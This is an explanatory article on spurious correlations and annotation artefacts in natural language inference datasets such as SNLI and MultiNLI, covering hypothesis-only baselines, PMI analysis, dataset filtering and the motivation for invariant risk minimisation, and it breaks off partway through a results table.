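# Spurious correlations in natural language inference and invariant risk minimisation: how the method works and when it fails

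## Natural language inference, ordinary training and shifts between datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it must treat as true, and a hypothesis. It labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Researchers use the task to test language understanding, and since 2015 they have been able to train models on hundreds of thousands of pairs that crowd workers, people hired online for small jobs, wrote for this purpose. Models score well on these datasets partly because of spurious correlations, which are links between a surface feature of the text, such as the word "not", and a label. These links arise from the way the workers wrote and may not hold elsewhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method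 that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is meant to keep models from depending on them.

### The task and its two main datasets

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which was about a hundred times the size of any earlier resource of its type. The instructions to the crowd workers included a worked example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

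| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise leaves both open |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The same dogs cannot run and sit at once |

The contradiction label needs a convention, because sentences that seem to conflict can both be true if they describe different scenes. Two dogs can run through a field while other pets sit on a couch. Bowman and colleagues discuss a clearer example, the pair "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic", which is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same boat and neutral if they describe different boats. To settle such cases, Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences to a single scene. The premises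 were captions from Flickr30k, an existing collection of photo descriptions. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three alternative captions, one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Asking for one hypothesis per label also kept the labels balanced.

About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs in this way, 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four other workers chose a label without knowing the one chosen by the pair's author. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. The labels are therefore mostly sound, but a dataset can contain misleading regularities even when nearly every pair has the right label.

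SNLI's photo captions use a narrow range of English, and fewer than 1% of its development pairs contain a modal verb such as "should" or a verb of belief such as "think". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) to widen the range. It has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training, with premises from ten genres. The training data covers five of these, namely fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five, including fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 commission, appear only in the development and test data. The matched test set covers the training genres, and the mismatched test set covers the others.

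MultiNLI's workers wrote hypotheses in almost the same way as SNLI's. They wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) relies on this similarity to treat the three labels as equivalent in both datasets.

### How a classifier learns the task

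A neural NLI model has two parts. The representation, written $\Phi$, turns the premise and hypothesis into a list of numbers (a vector), and the classifier, written $w$, turns that vector into three scores called logits, one for each label. The whole model is the two in sequence, $f = w \circ \Phi$. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, z_2, z_3$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

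If the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label $y$. Here the loss is 0.24 if the correct label is entailment and 3.24 if it is contradiction, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a confident correct answer. The training procedure computes which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves it slightly, and repeats this over many batches of examples.

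Researchers usually start with a model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text and continue training it on the task, which is called fine-tuning. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is the standard example. It was first trained on books and English Wikipedia to predict hidden words and to judge whether one passage actually followed another in the source. For NLI, the model takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence with a special marker in front, and the final vector at that marker's position represents the pair.

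In the smaller version of BERT this vector has 768 entries, so a classifier for three labels adds only 2,304 new weights to a model of 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts both the old and new weights, so almost everything the model learns about the task goes into the representation, which is also the part that IRM acts on. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on MultiNLI's matched test set and 85.9% on the mismatched one. Stronger models have long since surpassed both versions, but Dranker, He and Belinkov used the smaller one to test IRM on real NLI data in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021).

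### Empirical risk minimisation and its assumption

The procedure just described has a general name, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) credits the principle to Vladimir Vapnik's work of 1991. With $n$ training pairs $x_i$, their labels $y_i$ and a loss function $\ell$, ERM looks for the model with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

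A model should have a low loss on examples it has not seen. The average loss on the training set is a good proxy for this when the set is large enough and the training examples and later ones are independent draws from the same distribution of inputs and labels. It then makes no difference why a feature predicts the label. If hypotheses with a negation word are mostly contradictions in the training data, they will mostly be contradictions in the test data too, so a model gains accuracy by using the word.

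Common ways of building test sets make it look safer than it is to assume that test data will resemble training data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, but MNIST's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling also removed the information about what changed from writer to writer and what did not. SNLI's test set has a similar weakness. The same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for the training and test sets, following the same instructions with the same kind of captions, so a model can score well on the test set while relying heavily on the workers' habits.

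Accuracy across datasets is a first indication of how much the condition matters. The table shows results from Bowman and colleagues, who used an LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word), and from Williams and colleagues, who used ESIM, one of the strongest NLI models of its day. SICK is a smaller, older NLI dataset.

| Model | Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SNLI | SNLI | 77.6% |
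| LSTM | SNLI | SICK | 46.7% |
| ESIM | SNLI | SNLI | 86.7% |
| ESIM | MultiNLI | SNLI | 60.7% |
| ESIM | MultiNLI | MultiNLI, matched | 72.3% |
| ESIM | MultiNLI | MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.1% |

The LSTM loses 31 points when it moves from SNLI to SICK. The ESIM trained on MultiNLI loses about 12 when it moves to SNLI, where it scores 26 points below the ESIM trained on SNLI. Moving to the unfamiliar genres in MultiNLI's mismatched test set lowers scores very little. A plausible explanation is that the premises come from new sources but the writing task is the same, so the regularities that the task produced still hold. The figures do not prove this, because captions also differ from the MultiNLI genres in length and vocabulary, and the labels themselves may have shifted on SICK. The LSTM labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, which Bowman and colleagues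 thought might reflect small differences in how the annotators saw the task. *Weighted Risk Invariance* also points to cases in which ERM generalises well to new data, for reasons that nobody fully understands.

### Environments and the out-of-distribution goal

To reason about such changes one needs a name for the units between which the data change. An environment $e$ is a part of the data, or a data source, with its own distribution of inputs and labels, $P(X^e, Y^e)$. SNLI and MultiNLI can count as two environments, and so can two subsets of SNLI with different proportions of some feature. The risk of a model in an environment is its expected loss there:

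$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X^e), Y^e\big)\big]$$

With training environments of equal size, ERM on the pooled data minimises the average of their risks. Arjovsky and colleagues set a harder target. Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ be the environments available for training and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ the much larger set in which the model might have to work. The out-of-distribution goal is to make the worst risk in the larger set as low as possible:

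$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Nobody can compute this maximum, because there is no data from most of the environments it covers. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) explains that without data from the test environment, one has to assume that something stays the same between training and testing, and that methods differ in what they assume and how they estimate it. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ also needs limits, because no model could do well in every environment if the set included a source whose annotators used "contradiction" for pairs labelled "neutral" in SNLI. For NLI, a sensible set includes environments that differ in topic, style and writers' habits but use the labels with the same meanings.

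### Spurious and stable features

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Dranker and colleagues define bias in an NLI dataset in nearly the same terms, as a correlation between a feature and a label with no guarantee of holding outside the dataset. A stable feature is the opposite case. Write $B(x)$ for the value of a feature in example $x$. The feature is stable if, for any two environments $e$ and $e'$ in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$,

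$$P\big(Y^e = y \mid B(X^e) = b\big) = P\big(Y^{e'} = y \mid B(X^{e'}) = b\big)$$

for every label $y$ and every value $b$ that occurs in both.

Negation words are the usual example of a spurious correlation in NLI. Dranker and colleagues give a premise in which three bikers stop in town, with the hypothesis "The bikers didn't stop in the town." The label is contradiction. In another pair, the premise describes a barefoot woman reading a book and entails the hypothesis "A woman isn't wearing any shoes," which also contains a negation. A model that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation labels the first pair correctly but not the second. Pairs like the first are common in SNLI because crowd workers often negate the premise when they need a false sentence, as Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues documented in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference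 Data* (2018). According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the correlation between negation and contradiction is absent from text that people produce under more natural conditions. The share of contradictions among sentences with a negation therefore changes with the source. Whether the premise rules out the hypothesis is a stable feature, because that is what the contradiction label means.

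A good model still has to take account of negation. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label, and its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example produces the label. The name of a director in a film review scores low on both, so a model that judges whether the review is favourable can safely discard it. A negation word scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. If the premise has a sum growing over time and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", nobody can label the pair without knowing that "not" is there. The model has to read the word together with what it negates and with the premise. Removing only the direct step from the word to the label is more delicate than deleting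 the feature. When Joshi and colleagues removed such necessary features from a model's representation, its performance dropped significantly.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a small artificial grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even if changing the feature would not change the label, and that a feature that does affect the label can be uncorrelated with it. Since nearly every feature of a text correlates with the label to some degree, he concludes that identifying the correlations that threaten a model's reliability requires domain knowledge.

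Differences between training environments can provide further evidence about which features are spurious. An invented example uses only pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word. Suppose that 85% of these pairs are contradictions in one training environment and 95% in another. The rule "negation means contradiction" is then wrong on 15% and 5% of them, or 10% on average. Suppose also that a second rule, which compares the hypothesis with the premise, is wrong on 12% in both environments because the comparison is hard. If training on the pooled data has to choose between the two rules, it selects the first. In a third environment, where only 10% of such pairs are contradictions, the first rule is wrong on 90% of them and the second still on 12%, so the second is far better by the out-of-distribution goal. The training data contained a hint of this, since the first rule's error changed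 between the two environments and the second's did not, but pooling the data removed it. This raises the question of whether a training procedure can use the difference between environments to produce a model that keeps the stable feature and drops the spurious one.

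## How writing instructions leave clues in NLI data

SNLI's crowd workers had to write three hypotheses for each caption. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that many workers found methods that worked for almost every caption, which let them write much faster. Each method favours certain words or a certain sentence length. These patterns become artefacts, features that predict the label because of how people made the data.

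### What workers write for each label

One of SNLI's premises describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock." This replaces the woman and the men with "people" and the exact number with a minimum, making the sentence vaguer and safer to call true. For neutral, the worker kept the woman selling her sticks and added "to help provide for her family", a plausible purpose that the premise leaves open. For contradiction, the worker wrote that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan and colleagues found traces of the same methods throughout SNLI and MultiNLI.

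| Label | Common method | Words that become frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Replace a specific word with a general one, or an exact number with a vague one | animal, instrument, outdoors, person, some, at least |
| Neutral | Add a detail, cause or purpose that the premise leaves open | tall, sad, first, favorite, because |
| Contradiction | Negate the premise, or describe something that rules it out | nobody, no, never, sleeping, naked |

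*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes much the same habits and also lists phrases about intentions, such as "going to" and "waiting for", as signs of a neutral hypothesis. In its data, every hypothesis that contained "nobody is" was a contradiction.

Some of the telltale words make sense only when you consider the captions. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) noticed that "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps" were among the ten most frequent words that strongly indicated contradiction in SNLI. The photos mostly show people doing things they could not do while asleep. Mentions of cats also indicate contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

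Some of these words may have come from the instructions. In the worked example about the two dogs, the entailed sentence mentions "animals outdoors" and gives no number, the neutral sentence adds a purpose, and the contradiction mentions a couch. Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers. About four in five SNLI hypotheses containing "couch" are contradictions, which fits their explanation, but a couch is also an obvious place to put someone when contradicting a caption set outdoors.

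Hypothesis length also differs between the labels, since adding a detail makes a sentence longer. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. The difference is smaller in MultiNLI, whose genres vary more in sentence length.

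Workers also seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. With equal numbers of each label, about 96% of the pairs with this property are entailments, but only about 3% of all pairs have it. The 96% is the artefact's strength, the probability of the associated label given the artefact, and the 3% is its prevalence, the share of examples that carry it. This is an overlap artefact, which one can see only by comparing the two sentences, whereas negation words, vague nouns and length are hypothesis artefacts, visible in the hypothesis alone.

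### Finding the telltale words with pointwise mutual information

To find such words without guessing them in advance, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word $w$ and a label $c$ it is

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

where $p(w,c)$ is the share of training hypotheses that contain the word and have the label, $p(w)$ is the share that contain the word, and $p(c)$ is the share that have the label. If the word and the label were independent, the numerator would equal the denominator and the PMI would be zero.

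Counts for a worked example come from Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, who list frequent words in a part of SNLI with 133,629 training pairs. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, and 84% of these cases, or about 1,467, are contradictions. If a third of all the pairs are contradictions, then

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{1467/133629}{(1747/133629) \times 1/3} = \log 2.52 \approx 0.92$$

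"Sleeping" and the contradiction label thus occur together two and a half times as often as they would by chance. The number of pairs cancels out, so the PMI is the logarithm of $p(c \mid w)/p(c)$, the artefact's strength divided by the label's overall frequency. With three equally common labels, the PMI cannot exceed $\log 3$, about 1.10, which it reaches when a word occurs with only one label.

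Rare words can easily get a high PMI by chance. "Balances" occurs only 11 times in the same data, 9 of them in entailed hypotheses, yet its PMI with entailment is 0.90, almost the same as that of "sleeping" with contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI. Adding 100 to each word's count for each label gives "sleeping" 1,567 contradictions out of 2,047 cases and lowers its PMI only to 0.83. "Balances" then has 109 entailments out of 311 cases, just over a third, and its PMI falls to 0.05.

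Even the words that remain after this correction are not very frequent. "Nobody" has a strength of 93% for contradiction but occurs in only about 0.4% of hypotheses. The clues are numerous and mostly small, so banning a short list of words would not remove them. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) also found clues in phrases by searching for short sequences of words, some with gaps, that occur mostly with one label. In SNLI, at least 500 hypotheses contain the phrase "tall human", and 99.7% of them are neutral. A few workers who reused a template may well account for this odd phrase. In MultiNLI, the phrases that best predict contradiction, such as "There are no", still reach about 92%, but those that best predict entailment reach only about 72%.

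### Classifying without the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline measures how well all these clues together predict the label. It is a classifier trained on hypotheses and their labels that never receives a premise. If the hypotheses contained no clues, it could do no better than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText for this baseline, a simple text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words.

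| Test set | fastText, hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 52.3% | 35.2% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded from the first result that artefacts are enough to classify about two thirds of SNLI. That accuracy includes some lucky guesses. A classifier that had a decisive clue for half of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest would also score about 67%. By the same calculation, decisive clues for about 31% of the pairs would produce the score on matched MultiNLI. These shares are only illustrations, because real clues vary in strength. The shares also depend on the classifier, and BERT reached 72% when Proebsting and Poliak gave it only the hypotheses from SNLI.

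The classifier loses less than two points on the unfamiliar genres of mismatched MultiNLI, so the clues evidently depend more on the writing task than on the topic. A high hypothesis-only score proves only that a dataset contains clues, but other tests are needed to show whether a model that also receives the premise relies on them.

### Comparing datasets by how people made them

Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, grouped by how they were built. In elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis for a given label. In judged datasets, software or an existing source supplied the sentence pairs and people chose the labels. Recast datasets were converted automatically from data that researchers had annotated for other tasks. Accuracies are on test data, except for MultiNLI, which uses the matched development set.

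| Dataset | Construction | Pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
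| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model beats the most common label on six of the ten datasets, and its gain is by far the largest on SNLI. Its gain of 21 points on SPR is about as large as on MultiNLI but has a different cause. SPR's hypotheses attribute properties to the participants in an event, and general knowledge is often enough to judge them. For example, experts are sentient and a campaign is not, regardless of the premise. This knowledge lets a model predict the label without the premise, but it also holds outside the dataset, so it is not a spurious clue like the word "nobody".

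Clues can arise even when nobody writes the hypotheses by hand. In FN+, software produced them by replacing a word in the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often gave ungrammatical sentences labelled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses and found that 88% of those the model correctly labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it correctly labelled not entailed.

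Four of the datasets may contain clues that the classifier missed. They are the smallest, with at most 10,000 pairs each, and a neural classifier may need more examples than that to learn weak clues. The failure on DPR is clearly due to the model. DPR's hypotheses repeat the whole premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun, so a competent reader could judge them without the premise.

A better test showed that SICK, which had seemed clean, contains some of the same clues as SNLI. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained hypothesis-only models on the large elicited datasets and tested them on others. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random example with a given label above a random example without it, averaged over the labels. Chance is 0.5. A model trained on SNLI reached 0.85 on SNLI itself,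 0.63 on matched MultiNLI and 0.625 on SICK.

On JOCI the same model scored 0.51, and one trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The comparison with SNLI is unusually clean because Zhang and colleagues used a part of JOCI whose premises come from SNLI's training data. Only the hypotheses have a different origin, since software generated them from world knowledge. What a model learned from SNLI's hypotheses is useless once the workers' habits are gone, as expected of a spurious correlation when the environment changes.

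### Why deleting the easy examples does not clean the data

Deleting every training example that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right can replace one artefact with another, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. Suppose that 100 hypotheses contain the word "no" and 80 of them are contradictions. Deleting those 80 leaves 20 hypotheses with "no", none of which is a contradiction. The word now rules out contradiction, which makes it a stronger and more misleading clue than before.

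Deleting examples also removes sound ones. An NLI model should learn that a dog is an animal, and it can learn this from many of the easy entailments. The problem is the mix of examples, in which certain kinds of hypothesis appear too often under certain labels. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the clues across the labels. Zhang and colleagues tried this by weighting each pair by roughly one divided by the probability of its label given the hypothesis alone.

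Liu and colleagues measured the cost of deletion by removing every SNLI training pair with a phrase whose strength exceeded a threshold. For comparison, they trained the same model on random subsets of the same size and label mix. These are the results for InferSent, a model that encodes the two sentences separately:

| Strength above which a phrase counts | Training pairs left | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy with a random subset |
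|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67.4% | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| 70% | 43.8% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 19.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 66.9% | 76.4% |

Because SNLI's test set contains the same clues, some loss of accuracy is expected and does not prove that the model became worse at inference. Deletion at the 70% threshold removed more than half of the training data. It raised accuracy on test pairs whose phrases pointed to the wrong label from 56.0% to 61.5%, which was still far below accuracy on pairs whose phrases pointed to the right one.

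Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied AFLite, a filter that needs no list of phrases. It first trains RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on a tenth of the data and uses the model's internal vectors to represent the remaining pairs. It then splits these pairs at random many times, training a simple linear classifier on one part of each split and predicting the labels of the other. A pair's predictability score is the share of predictions for that pair that are correct. The filter deletes the pairs with the highest scores and repeats the procedure until too few predictable pairs remain.

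AFLite reduced SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000, and the accuracy of the best model fell from 92% on the original data to 62% on the filtered data. Not all 30 points should be attributed to artefacts, because RoBERTa's vectors represent the premise as well as the hypothesis, so a pair can be predictable because the inference is simple and the model has learned it. Tests on other datasets are a better guide, and their results were mixed. Training on the filtered data improved accuracy on HANS, where word overlap often misleads, and on the first round of Adversarial NLI (from 58.5% to 65.1%), but hardly changed it on the second round (from 48.3% to 49.1%). Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9% on questions about who did what to whom. On questions that need world knowledge, training on a random subset of the same size gave higher accuracy (56.4%) than training on the filtered data (53.9%).

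### Are newer datasets cleaner?

If crowd workers' haste were the only cause of these clues, hypotheses written by language models might contain fewer of them. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained a separate BERT classifier on the hypotheses alone from each of four sources, the three models and SNLI's human writers, and tested each classifier on all four.

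| Trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

All three models left stronger clues than the crowd workers had. GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as SNLI's in a sample of 300 pairs, yet its hypotheses were the easiest to classify without a premise, partly because it repeated phrases. "Swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set. The models also copied from the prompt, which used "someone" in an example of a neutral hypothesis. All 4,092 of Llama's training hypotheses with that word are neutral. In their 2025 paper, Proebsting and Poliak found that ten words were enough to classify more than 60% of each model's hypotheses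 correctly, whereas on SNLI ten words did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

A classifier trained on SNLI is more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%). Given the same instructions, people and GPT-4 seem to have used some of the same writing patterns, GPT-4 more consistently. The experiment used a single prompt and no filtering, and the models had no access to what they had written for earlier captions, so they could not avoid repeating it. More careful generation might leave fewer clues in the data.

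In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had two newer language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write hypotheses for sentences from new Wikipedia pages under two sets of instructions. One set followed MultiNLI's instructions and included MultiNLI examples. The other forbade the best-known clues, including negation in contradictions. A simple hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 54.3% on MultiNLI itself, 65.5% on the new hypotheses in MultiNLI's style and 41.9% on those written under the stricter rules. Negation words occurred in 39% of the contradictions in the first style and in none in the second. Because the same models wrote both sets of hypotheses, this is good evidence that the instructions and examples shape the clues.

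This result is weaker evidence that the second style is free of clues. There were only 148 hypotheses of that kind, and the classifier could recognise only habits found in MultiNLI. New rules may produce new habits, and finding those would take a classifier trained on many hypotheses written under the same rules. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's classifier was trained this way on hypotheses from Adversarial NLI, whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model. It scored 42.0% to 43.1%, so the clues there are weaker than in MultiNLI but probably not absent.

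*SEA-NLI* (2026) concludes that its dataset about Southeast Asian cultures is robust against simple artefacts. Two Gemma language models that saw only the hypotheses reached F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. But if the scores are averages over the three labels, a model that gave every hypothesis the same label would score only about 17%, so a low score can mean that the models defaulted to one answer when they had no premise. Unless the models had first trained on many of SEA-NLI's hypotheses with their labels, they could not have learned its writers' habits, and the test could not have detected those habits.

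## Why trained models rely on the clues

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that helps predict the label, including an artefact. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) worked out when this does harm, using a model small enough to solve exactly.

### How training weighs a clue against a stable feature

In Li's model, the label $Y$ and two features, $Z$ and $S$, each take the value $+1$ or $-1$. The stable feature $Z$ matches the label equally often in every environment, while the shortcut $S$ matches it more often in some environments than in others. Let $\gamma$ be the correlation of $Z$ with the label and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation of $S$ with the label in the training data. A feature with correlation $c$ matches the label in a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of the examples, so a feature with correlation 0.8 matches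 it in 90% of them. The classifier computes $w_Z Z + w_S S$ and predicts the sign of the result.

Suppose first that $Z$ always matches the label. The slope of the training loss with respect to the shortcut's weight, at the point where that weight is zero, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_S} = -\bar\rho \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{w_Z}}$$

This is negative whenever $\bar\rho$ is positive, so training gives the shortcut some weight even though the classifier already has a perfect feature. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident, and the shortcut adds confidence on most examples. Li proves that, with a penalty on large weights, $w_S$ stays below $w_Z$, so $Z$ still determines every prediction and accuracy does not fall.

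If the stable feature is also imperfect, however, the shortcut gets the larger weight and decides every prediction once $\bar\rho$ exceeds $\gamma$. The two invented rules for negated hypotheses, wrong on 10% and 12% of the pairs, correspond to correlations of 0.80 and 0.76, so by this criterion the classifier would follow the negation rule. Whether this hurts accuracy depends on the test data. In one of Li's simulations, $\gamma$ is 0.55 and $\bar\rho$ is 0.80, which makes the stable feature right on 77.5% of the training examples and the shortcut right on 90%. In a test environment where the shortcut's correlation is 0.70, it is still right on 85% of examples, so it remains a good feature to use. Where the correlation is −0.30, the same classifier is right on only 35%.

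The same loss also suggests an order of learning. When both weights are zero, the slopes are $-\gamma/2$ and $-\bar\rho/2$, so the weight of the more predictive feature grows faster at first. A neural network must also build its features from the words, and some are much easier to build than others. For example, it can detect "not" in the hypothesis from a single word, but it needs the whole sentence to work out who did what to whom.

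*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) explains why training data seldom rules out the easier function. The explanation relies on sensitivity, which is roughly the number of single changes to an input that would change its label. A rule that looks only for negation has low sensitivity because most edits leave the negation word unchanged. Real inference has high sensitivity because changing any of several words can change the answer. Natural datasets contain very few pairs of examples that differ in a single word, so a function with low sensitivity can fit them well, and a learner that prefers simple functions will choose it. The paper assumes this preference and does not measure it in NLI models.

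### Why the counterexamples have little effect

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted how often MultiNLI's training pairs support or contradict three simple rules. Each rule is a special case of the one above it in the table, so the counts overlap.

| Rule | What the premise supposedly entails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
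| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made up of its words | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause within it | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The pairs covered by the overlap rule are only 0.6% of the training set. A model that gave all of them an 89% probability of entailment would have an average loss of about 0.34 on them, counting neutral and contradiction as one label. Learning the syntax needed to label them perfectly would therefore lower the average loss on the whole training set by only about 0.002.

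The 261 contradicting pairs are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can handle these with a second shallow rule that predicts contradiction whenever a negation disappears. The overlap rule then fails on only the other 128 pairs and is right about 94% of the time. Some of the remaining pairs require attention to word order, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", but there are very few of them.

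McCoy and colleagues suspect that any NLI dataset written by crowd workers has this shortage, since MultiNLI has it despite its many genres. More data of the same kind would not help. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer who discards a share $r$ of the examples in which a given word appears with the "wrong" one of two labels. If the word originally appeared equally often with both labels, a share $1/(2-r)$ of its remaining examples have the favoured label. With $r = 0.5$ this is two thirds, however many examples the writer produces.

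### Measuring reliance on single words

A larger dataset does make slight correlations easier to detect, and perhaps to learn. Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI with the statistic

$$z = \frac{\hat p - 1/3}{\sqrt{(1/3)(2/3)/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs and $\hat p$ is the share of those cases with a given label. Suppose that a word occurs 10,000 times and 36% of the cases are neutral. Its PMI with the neutral label is only about 0.08, but its $z$ is 5.7, above the threshold of about 5 that applies after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. By this measure the words most clearly associated with neutral hypotheses are "for" and "to", which no list of suspicious words would include.

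Gardner and colleagues tested whether models learn such associations. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word to a trained model as its entire input, leaving the other sentence empty. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, was trained on SNLI and assigned the label a higher probability for the high-$z$ words than for the low-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The difference for entailment was only 2.2 points for a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the experiment measures a model's starting tendency and may not show how it treats the same words in a full sentence.

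### Easy and hard test pairs

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to measure how much models rely on the clues in ordinary test data. They called a test pair easy if the classifier labelled it correctly without the premise, and hard otherwise. Then they tested three strong models of the time, trained on the full data and given both sentences.

| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
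|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
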